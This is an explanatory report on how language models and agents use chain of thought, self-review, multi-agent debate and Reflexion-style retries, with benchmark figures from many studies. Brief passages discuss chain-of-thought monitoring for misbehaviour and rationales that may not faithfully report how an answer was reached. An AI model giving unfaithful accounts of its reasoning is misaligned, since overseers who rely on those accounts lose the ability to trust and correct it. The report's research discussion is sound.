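# Reflection, self-correction and debate in language-model agents

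## What reflection, debate and rationales are

Reflection is text in which a model examines its own earlier answer or attempt. Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A rationale is text in which a model gives reasons for an answer or action, whether to a user, to another model or to nobody in particular. Developers use reflection and debate mainly to catch mistakes. People also use the large amount of text these procedures produce to judge whether a system reached its answer for good reasons.

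*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a short word problem that can also show how each procedure works. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

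A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The software can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or pick one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, one different token early on can change the rest of the text. When Du and colleagues gave the gem problem to two copies of the same model, one answered 595. The other set up an equation for the number of rubies, arrived at 40 by guessing, and answered 225.

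Since each token depends on the text before it, what a model writes before its answer can change the answer. Researchers call reasoning written this way a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models at the time.

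Two of their control experiments help explain why. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before giving its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering outright, so on these problems the gain depended on what the text contained and on writing it before the answer.

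The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens. It holds the instructions, the question, everything the model has written so far, and any documents or messages the software has added. A model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it can examine an earlier answer only if the software puts that answer back into the window. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which take up room in the window and which the customer pays for but cannot read.

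The randomness of sampling also has a use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th of $m$ samples, and the sum counts how many samples ended in $a$. Choosing the most common answer is usually called majority vote, or self-consistency when one model supplies all the samples. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%.

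"Majority" voting is a loose name, because the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that solves a problem in only 30% of its samples. About 12 out of 40 samples would then give the correct answer, 595, which still wins if the other 28 scatter over many wrong totals. The same guide lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method. That can hold on average over a benchmark, but it fails on any question where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model misreads the problem in the same way in half its samples and arrives at 560, drawing more samples only makes 560 more likely to win. Voting matters for the rest of this report because it is an alternative to debate that uses less compute. It also draws on several answers, but the model generates each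 one without seeing the others.

Most developers use "agent" to mean a model that acts through tools in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, has a minimal example. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a request to a weather tool, the result (20°C and sunny) goes into the context, and the model writes its reply. The trace is the full written record of a run, including its chains of thought, reflections, messages and tool calls.

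Anthropic uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths. In much debate research, the participants are called agents, but they are copies of a model with no tools, and a script fixes the order of the rounds. These systems are workflows by Anthropic's definition.

### One problem, three procedures

Suppose a model solving the gem problem correctly finds that there are 140 rubies but subtracts the 35 a second time. It writes that there are 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and gives a total of 560.

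In the simplest procedure, the model reviews its own finished answer. The software puts the question and answer back into the context and prompts the model to criticise the answer, then prompts it again to revise the answer in light of the criticism. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) repeated this loop until it met a stopping condition. If the review goes well, the model points out that the number of emeralds depends only on the number of rubies, and revises its answer to 280 emeralds and 595 gems. But the model that made the mistake also writes the criticism, using the same question and with the faulty line still in its context, so it can accept the wrong 245 or even change the correct 140.

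Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model gets no information beyond the task and its own earlier output. With external feedback, the model also gets information from outside itself about whether the attempt worked, such as a test result or a tool's output. This feedback helps only if it bears on the mistake. A calculator would not help with the gems, because the arithmetic, 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, is correct.

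Reflection can also happen inside a single long chain of thought, before there is a finished answer to review. For example, the model might write 245, then "wait, emeralds are just twice the rubies, so 280", and only then give its answer. This needs no second prompt, and a user who sees only the final text won't know about the slip. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason this way using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one was not working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from self-correction, because the training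 also taught o1 to break problems into simpler steps.

In debate, the extra text comes from other instances of the model. Du and colleagues printed such an exchange for the gem problem. In the first round, one copy answered 225 and the other 595. The software then pasted the solutions into each copy's context and requested an updated response. In the second round, the first copy adopted the figure of 140 rubies, but then subtracted 35 from the emeralds and arrived at 560. The slip in this example comes from that response. The other copy stayed at 595, and in the third round both answered 595. A change of answer between rounds is called a flip. The first copy flipped twice, first from one wrong answer to another and then to the right one.

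The exchange alone does not establish that the second copy's argument persuaded the first. The first copy might have found its mistake if the software had merely told it to reconsider, or it might have changed its answer from 560 only because a peer had a different one. Researchers call the second case conformity, even when the peer is right, as it is here.

Debate staged to help a human judge has a different aim, which is to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) are about this kind of debate.

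Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022, and majority voting over sampled chains from March of that year. Self-Refine appeared in March 2023, as did Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on a failed attempt before trying again. The debate method of Du and colleagues followed in May. All of these methods prompt models whose training is already complete. Reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, instead learn in training to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. By 2026 developers were running agents in large teams. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April, divides a task among 300 sub-agents, and *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent delegates work to teammates that run in parallel. Such teams mostly divide up work instead of debating one answer, but their members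 still read one another's messages, so the effect of a peer's text on an agent matters there too.

### The kinds of text a reader may meet

These texts have different writers and relate to the answer in different ways, though people tend to call them all "the model's reasoning".

| Text | Who writes it, and when | Can it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model, before it answers | Yes, the answer builds on it |
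| Summary of the chain | Usually a second model, from the raw text | No |
| Progress update | The model, between tool calls | Yes, through the steps that follow |
| Explanation on request | The model, after it has answered | No, only later answers |
| Message to another agent | One agent, during a joint task | Yes, the other agent's answer |

Users of commercial products rarely see a raw chain of thought. OpenAI hid it when it introduced o1, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain for signs of misbehaviour, and showed a model-generated summary instead. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries, the reasoning model never receives them, and most of the company's recent models return no summary by default. Google also describes its thought summaries as synthesized versions of the raw thoughts. The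 "thinking" panel of a chat product therefore usually shows a paraphrase by another model, and findings from experiments on raw chains may not apply to it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write their chain of thought to one channel and the final answer to another, and whoever runs the model can read both. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* still advises builders not to show the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions.

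Under the same guidance, the software should drop the chain of thought from the context after the model gives its final answer and before the next turn. If the user then asks why the total was 595, the model writes an explanation without the original reasoning in its context. That explanation may be a good derivation of 595, but it can match the earlier reasoning only as far as the model happens to reconstruct it.

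### Improvement, faithfulness and introspection

In the last round of the gem debate, the first copy wrote that it had reviewed the other solutions and agreed with the agent that found 595. That message raises three questions that discussions of reflection and debate often conflate.

Researchers can tell whether the procedure improved the answer by scoring it before and after. The copy's first answer, 560, was wrong, and its final answer, 595, was right. Over many problems, a researcher can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, then compare the final accuracy with that of a method that uses less compute. The researcher can do all this without reading the reasons. Majority voting ignores the reasons too, and it can raise accuracy a good deal.

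Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually produced the answer, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The copy's message mentions a review but contains no new arithmetic. The copy might have switched because it checked the 280 emeralds, or just because a different total appeared in its context, and its message would read the same either way. Finding out requires an intervention, such as rerunning the round with the peer's reasoning deleted and its answer kept.

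A rationale can be faithful and still wrong. If the model did compute 245 emeralds and add them up, the chain of thought that leads to 560 accurately records a mistake. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers and found two that had done so by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. The other 48 were logically and mathematically sound, but they may not have been faithful, since a model can write a valid argument for an answer it reached another way. Wei and colleagues noted that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

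Introspection is a stronger notion. A model introspects when it reports facts about itself through access to its own states, rather than by inferring them from its training data or from text it can read. A rationale can be faithful without introspection. If a model writes 140 and then doubles that written figure, the text is an accurate record because the model used it to do the calculation. A true self-report does not prove introspection either. A model that calls itself unreliable at long sums may be repeating claims about language models from its training data, or drawing a conclusion from the crossed-out attempts in its context, as anyone reading the same text could. OpenAI's case for monitoring o1's hidden chain of thought depended on "assuming it is faithful and legible", a condition that a model could meet without introspection.

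## Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

Self-Refine, a 2023 method of intrinsic self-correction by Madaan and colleagues, gives one model three prompts in turn. The first prompt contains the task and a few worked examples, and the model writes a draft. The second contains the task, the draft and some examples of good criticism, and the model writes a critique. The third contains the task, the draft, the critique and examples of drafts improved in response to critiques, and the model writes a new draft. The software then puts the new draft into the second prompt, and the critique and revision steps repeat.

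The example critiques are meant to make the model's own critiques specific. In a task about speeding up programs, the model identified a loop that added the numbers from 1 to N as the slow part and proposed the formula N(N+1)/2 instead. Generic critiques helped less than specific ones. When ChatGPT rewrote a passage to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones, and 0 when it revised without any critique.

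The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and critique so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The software then returns the last draft.

The gains depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, the refined version won 74.6% of preferences and the first draft 25.4%. On grade-school maths, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques explain the difference, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of maths solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read a sample of failed revisions in maths and programming. In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% the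 model mishandled a good critique.

### Taking away the answer key

Other early papers had also reported large gains in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attributed those gains to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The software compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so a right answer was never revised and the score could not fall. This method has little practical use, because anyone who already has the correct answers has little need of the model.

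Huang and colleagues ran the same three steps (answer, review, answer again) with the key and without it:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With answer key | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems in its answer pushed it towards one of these wrong options.

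Huang and colleagues also found that one of Self-Refine's better results came from giving the model a clearer instruction after its first draft. The task was to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, and Self-Refine had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. The original first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, and only the critique prompt included a check for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and the refinement loop then lowered that to 75.1%.

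### The arithmetic of revision

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $s$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. After one round, the right answers are the ones that survived plus the ones the model repaired:

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)r$$

The change in accuracy is $(1-a)r - as$, which is positive only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

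Suppose a model spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. If it starts with 80 right out of 100, it keeps 72 and repairs 6, so its accuracy falls to 78%. If it starts with 50 right, it keeps 45 and repairs 15, so its accuracy rises to 60%. The break-even point for these rates is 75%, where the ratio of right to wrong answers, $a/(1-a)$, is 3. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the ratio is 19 at 95% accuracy. A model that starts there and spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every error.

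Measurements of two Llama models show the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 open-weight models changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. The larger model spoiled a smaller share, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89% and had few wrong answers to correct. The smaller model started at 17%, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points.

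Most published results give only the totals, which can limit $r$ and $s$ but don't determine them. In the GPT-4 test above, 191 of 200 answers were right before the first round of review and 183 after it. Reitich notes that only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. With the answer key, GPT-4 could not spoil a right answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 means it repaired exactly four.

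If the two rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would converge on $r/(r+s)$ whatever the starting point, which is 75% in the worked example. A model that started at 80% would go to 78%, then 76.8%, and one that started at 50% would go to 60%, then 66%. In practice the rates change, and the prompt is one cause. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with the neutral wording. The more forceful requests to switch added more new errors than new corrections.

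Self-review has to meet a higher threshold to improve the accuracy of a better model, and better models may also correct a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time with two less accurate models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model. DeepSeek corrected 16.7% of its errors, GPT-3.5 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. One explanation is that a strong model already avoids the easy mistakes, and those it still makes are hard for it to detect. For a model with 94% accuracy and DeepSeek's correction rate, review improves accuracy only if it turns fewer than about 1.1% of right answers into wrong ones.

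### Newer models on the same test

The models that Huang and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Newer models mostly avoid the accuracy losses that revision caused on GSM8K in 2023, though many still gain nothing from it. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K, compared with 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which scored about 92% on GSM8K before revision, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), however, Self-Refine raised the average GSM8K score of several models from 86.5% to 91.7%.

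Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. If a model runs out of tokens before stating a final answer, the grading program marks it wrong. A second attempt that does state an answer can then count as a correction, even if the original reasoning was fine. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates the change in accuracy when the program could read both answers from the change when it could read only one. In the 12 model-and-task pairs with a substantial share of unreadable answers, readability accounted for more of the change than new answers did. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the part due to new answers was close to zero. Models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did change their answers, often for the worse.

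To check this, Chen and colleagues took reasoning that the models had already written and forced them to state a readable answer from it. That closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the part due to new answers. The same problem may explain the largest gain in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA. GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first score was lower than that, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge was reducing it.

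GSM8K is also too easy to be a useful test of the strongest models. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, gave thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models a harder task. Each model had to choose among four designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw that only sometimes changed which design was best. The models then reviewed their choices, with no hint about whether they were right. The review helped the strongest models return to valid choices they had at first abandoned, but several other models made new errors. Some of the fixes may not be pure self-correction, because during the review the models could open files they had skipped the first time.

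### Why models miss their own errors

A model critiques its answer with the same knowledge it used to produce it, which is why it can accept its own answer of 245 emeralds in the gem problem. The critique prompt adds no information about the gems. Huang and colleagues argue that if the first prompt was good, an extra instruction like this can only move the model away from its best answer. That overstates the case, since a second pass gives the model more tokens to work with, but the argument does explain why asking for a review isn't the same as supplying information.

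There is also evidence that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In the simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the text "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui defines the blind spot as

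$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On average, 14 open-weight models without reasoning training recovered from an error in their own reply 64.5% less often than from the same error in a user's message. Lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, because the error was the same.

Presenting an error as the user's text seems to help much less when the error is one that models actually make. Tsui collected errors that models had made and not corrected, then presented them as the user's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The more likely explanation for the remaining 90% or so is that the models lacked the knowledge both to avoid these errors and to recognize them, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

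Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui links the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer stopping to fix a mistake, while the data for reasoning models is full of them, and those models show little or no blind spot. However, every item in this benchmark contains an error, so we can't tell from these figures how many correct answers adding "Wait" would spoil.

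### Second attempts and second reviews

A model's score may rise after reflection only because its second attempt was lucky. To test whether reflection itself helps, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, checked whether models repeated the same mistake. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to each invent or find four items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions, without copying any from the published tests. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

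Three language models graded every question, and one failing grade on any criterion was enough to reject it. The software returned the rejected questions to the model, which had to explain what had gone wrong, write advice for itself, and try again. The model therefore did get some outside information, because it was told which questions had failed. Since it retried only those, the pass rate could not go down, just as in the experiments that used an answer key.

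The pass rate rose by 0.216 on average, from about 0.23 to 0.44. But when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. The rate expected by chance was 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The excess is modest, but a model that had understood its mistake should have repeated it less often than chance would predict. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test, and submitted it again after reflecting. Retrying without reflection did about as well as two of the three styles of written advice. Only the style in which the model explained its error did better overall, and its advantage was not significant for six of the eight models individually. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a second attempt.

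One response to an unreliable review is to add another. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The model reviewed each one in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it. Song had found in an earlier experiment that this worked better than reviewing in the same session, which fits Tsui's results. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported findings that were genuine.

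One review scored 0.376. Adding a second lowered the score in all three versions that Song tried:

| Material for the second review | F1 | Planted errors found, of 5 | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 0.376 | 2.64 | 5.23 |
| The text and the reviewer's own questions | 0.293 | 2.96 | 9.17 |
| The text, the questions and an author model's answers | 0.303 | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| The text alone, in a fresh session | 0.263 | 3.10 | 9.70 |

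In the version with questions and answers, the second round added 0.37 new genuine findings per text and 3.24 false ones, a ratio of roughly one to nine. Song's explanation is that the model finds all the errors it can in the first round. When asked for more, it reports matters of style and hypothetical edge cases. In pilot runs, it also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the text.

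Song counted any finding that did not match a planted error as false, so a reviewer got no credit for noticing a real flaw that had not been planted. The second round also found more of the planted errors, which might be useful to a human editor who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. In an automatic loop, no editor dismisses the false alarms, so a model that acts on every finding may change something that was right, which raises $s$.

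### Where critique helps

Self-review works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested this with Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. With one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

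The pattern also held within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easily a solver could verify an answer to each task, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (rank correlation 0.65). Revision had no effect or made results worse on tasks that scored low for both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending a film. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling more answers, so some of these gains may come from the extra computation.

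Their other results show why a gain in accuracy can mislead. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% after reviewing its answers, but it also changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score rose overall because it had few correct answers to lose. The result looks more like answering the questions again from scratch than finding errors.

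Writing is the other favourable case. A reply or an essay has many acceptable versions, so a revision rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the model can often identify what a draft lacks. Madaan and colleagues tested whether their gains came merely from producing more text by having ChatGPT write four independent drafts. Human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. Huang and colleagues also accepted that self-correction could improve style and safety, arguing that models are much better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than whether a proof is sound.

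Self-review can fail even when a task is open-ended. The trick questions in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment had countless acceptable answers, but a model could not tell from a question's text whether someone had already published it. A model can also revise too much when nothing indicates that a draft is good enough to keep. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

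## Reflection with tests, tools and memory

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave agents a signal of success or failure after each attempt, which the Codenames player lacked. They also added a memory for written lessons from failed attempts.

Reflexion has three roles: an actor, an evaluator and a reflector. The actor and the reflector are language models, often the same one with different prompts. The evaluator can be a model, a test program or a simple rule. The loop runs as follows:

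1. The actor attempts the task with any earlier lessons in its context. This produces a record $\tau_t$ of what it did and observed.
2. The evaluator computes a score $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$, which is often just success or failure. The loop ends if the attempt succeeded or the agent has no attempts left.
3. The reflector reads the record, the score and the earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson $sr_t$.
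4. The software adds the lesson to memory, which usually holds only the last one to three, resets the task and returns to step 1.

Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next attempt differs only because of the new text in the context and random sampling. A verdict of success or failure carries very little information, so the rest of the lesson has to come from the record of the attempt or from what the model already knows.

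One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It reached desk 1, which had both, but took the mug to desk 2, which had no lamp. It tried twice to switch on the lamp, and the attempt failed. The agent then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

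The lesson worked even though its diagnosis was wrong. The order of the search made no difference, since the agent picked up the mug first on the second attempt too. The first attempt failed because the agent had walked away from the lamp. The lesson helped because it included the lamp's location, which the agent had already seen.

### The success signal in the original results

With lessons, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The same agent without lessons stopped improving after six or seven. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent with a search tool from 39% to 51%. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. Shinn and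 colleagues also tried Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful.

The signals behind these results varied widely. In one version of the ALFWorld experiment, a rule triggered reflection when the agent had taken more than 30 actions, or had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times. This rule requires no knowledge of the solution. On HotPotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one, so the result is open to Huang and colleagues' objection about answer keys.

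The comparison with plain retrying is still informative, because the answers of the agents without lessons were checked against the same answer key. Shinn and colleagues report that those agents never solved a HotPotQA question they had failed at first. This is surprising because their sampling was random enough for answers to vary.

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and the software ran them. This feedback is only partly external. Running the code shows what it does, but the expected results come from the model, so the tests can be based on the same misreading of the problem as the code.

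### Several critics in place of one

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the Reflexion experiments in *MAR* (Multi-Agent Reflexion) and found that the agent often restated or defended its faulty reasoning in the lesson. In programming tasks, it would make the same off-by-one error again. They attributed this to using a single model to act, evaluate and reflect, and replaced the reflector with a group of critics.

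After a failed attempt, a judge model prompts each critic for a diagnosis. The critics then agree or disagree with one another's diagnoses, for at most two rounds. The judge condenses the discussion into one lesson, which goes into the actor's memory as before. The actor, the judge and the critics are all GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the critics differ only in the personas their prompts assign. The HotPotQA personas include a skeptic, who questions every assumption, and a logician, who checks whether the answer matches the question exactly. The programming personas are a senior engineer, a test engineer and a code reviewer.

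| Benchmark | No lessons | Reflexion | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

MAR made roughly 300 to 400 model calls per task, about three times as many as Reflexion. On HotPotQA, it answered three more questions correctly. Its gain on HumanEval was larger, but some of that may come from an extra attempt, since MAR had three attempts at each problem and Ozer and colleagues describe their Reflexion runs as one attempt and one retry. They also did not test critics without personas, or a single reflector with the same number of calls, so we can't tell whether the personas helped.

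### What the written lesson adds

In the experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues, most of the gain from reflection came from having a second attempt at all. To measure what a lesson adds, researchers have to keep the retry and take away or spoil the lesson. Shinn and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| Tests | Written lesson | Problems solved, of 50 |
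|---|---|---|
| No | No (one attempt) | 30 |
| No | Yes | 26 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 34 |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its code was right, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. In the revision arithmetic, it had a high $s$. With tests but no lesson, the agent saw which tests had failed, but its fixes did not address those failures. Only tests and a lesson together beat a single attempt. Each difference is four problems, so much of it could be due to chance. On HotPotQA, a written lesson improved accuracy by 8 points more than putting the previous attempt back into the context.

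Several papers from 2026 also suggest that reflection helps more than a record of past attempts alone, though some of them study lessons as an aid to training. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. When the researchers replaced the lesson with the record of the first attempt and a generic instruction to retry, the model learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward. In *AEL* (2026), removing reflection but keeping the agent's memory reduced its score from 2.13 to 1.68. Adding a component that extracted reusable skills from experience reduced the score by 1.11.

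The benefit depends on what the lesson contains. *SRPO* (2026) reports that reflections taken from a different problem, or with their meaning scrambled, gave no improvement over the baseline on the 2024 AIME, so having text in the right format is not enough. For one geometry problem, the matching reflection was that the base of a figure lay along the x-axis and had length 4, while the mismatched one was to use arithmetic modulo 7. The matching reflection is a fact about the problem, like the location of the lamp, and does not diagnose an error.

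A lesson based on wrong evidence may be worse than none. In *REFLEX* (2026), a critic model received a record of the agent's earlier behaviour on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm. The agent needed an average of 5.5 model calls to reach a target score with the correct record, 9.5 with a blank record, 10.3 with no critic, and 14.7 with a shuffled record. There were only ten runs per condition, and the standard errors ranged from 1.6 to 4.4 calls, so the order of the last three is uncertain. Every run eventually reached the target, so the evidence affected only how quickly the agent got there.

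*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested coding agents that set up engineering simulations, run them and repair the ones that fail. The agent solved 106 of 110 tasks whether or not it was told to reflect on the files before each run. The paper's proposed explanation is that current coding models already reread and check their work without being told to. This is plausible, but the agent failed only four tasks without the instruction, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement. It also tested reflection before a run, rather than reflection on a run that had failed.

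It is less clear that agents identify the true cause of a failure, even when they succeed on the next attempt. In another of Shinn and colleagues' examples, the agent had to name the best-known role that an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* played in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It first gave the role of Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film. In the published lesson, the agent blamed a search for the wrong title and planned to search for Gorden Kaye, which would repeat the mistake. It succeeded after searching for Sam Kelly, who was in both. In a third example, the agent wrote that it had wrongly assumed two writers shared a profession. Both were novelists, and its actual mistake was to add "screenwriter".

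Three examples can't establish how common this is, and neither Shinn and colleagues nor Ozer and colleagues counted how often a lesson named the true cause. The examples do show that a successful retry is poor evidence that the agent understood its mistake.

### Proof checkers and teams of agents

In mathematics and programming, the loop often takes a simpler form. A model writes a proof or program, a checker accepts it or returns errors, and the model repairs the work and submits it again. With a reliable checker, the loop stops at the first right answer. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

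$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would solve 88% of problems within 20 attempts. A model that keeps making the same mistake would do worse, and one that uses the error messages well would do better.

The most reliable checkers in wide use are proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. The kernel also has versions in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

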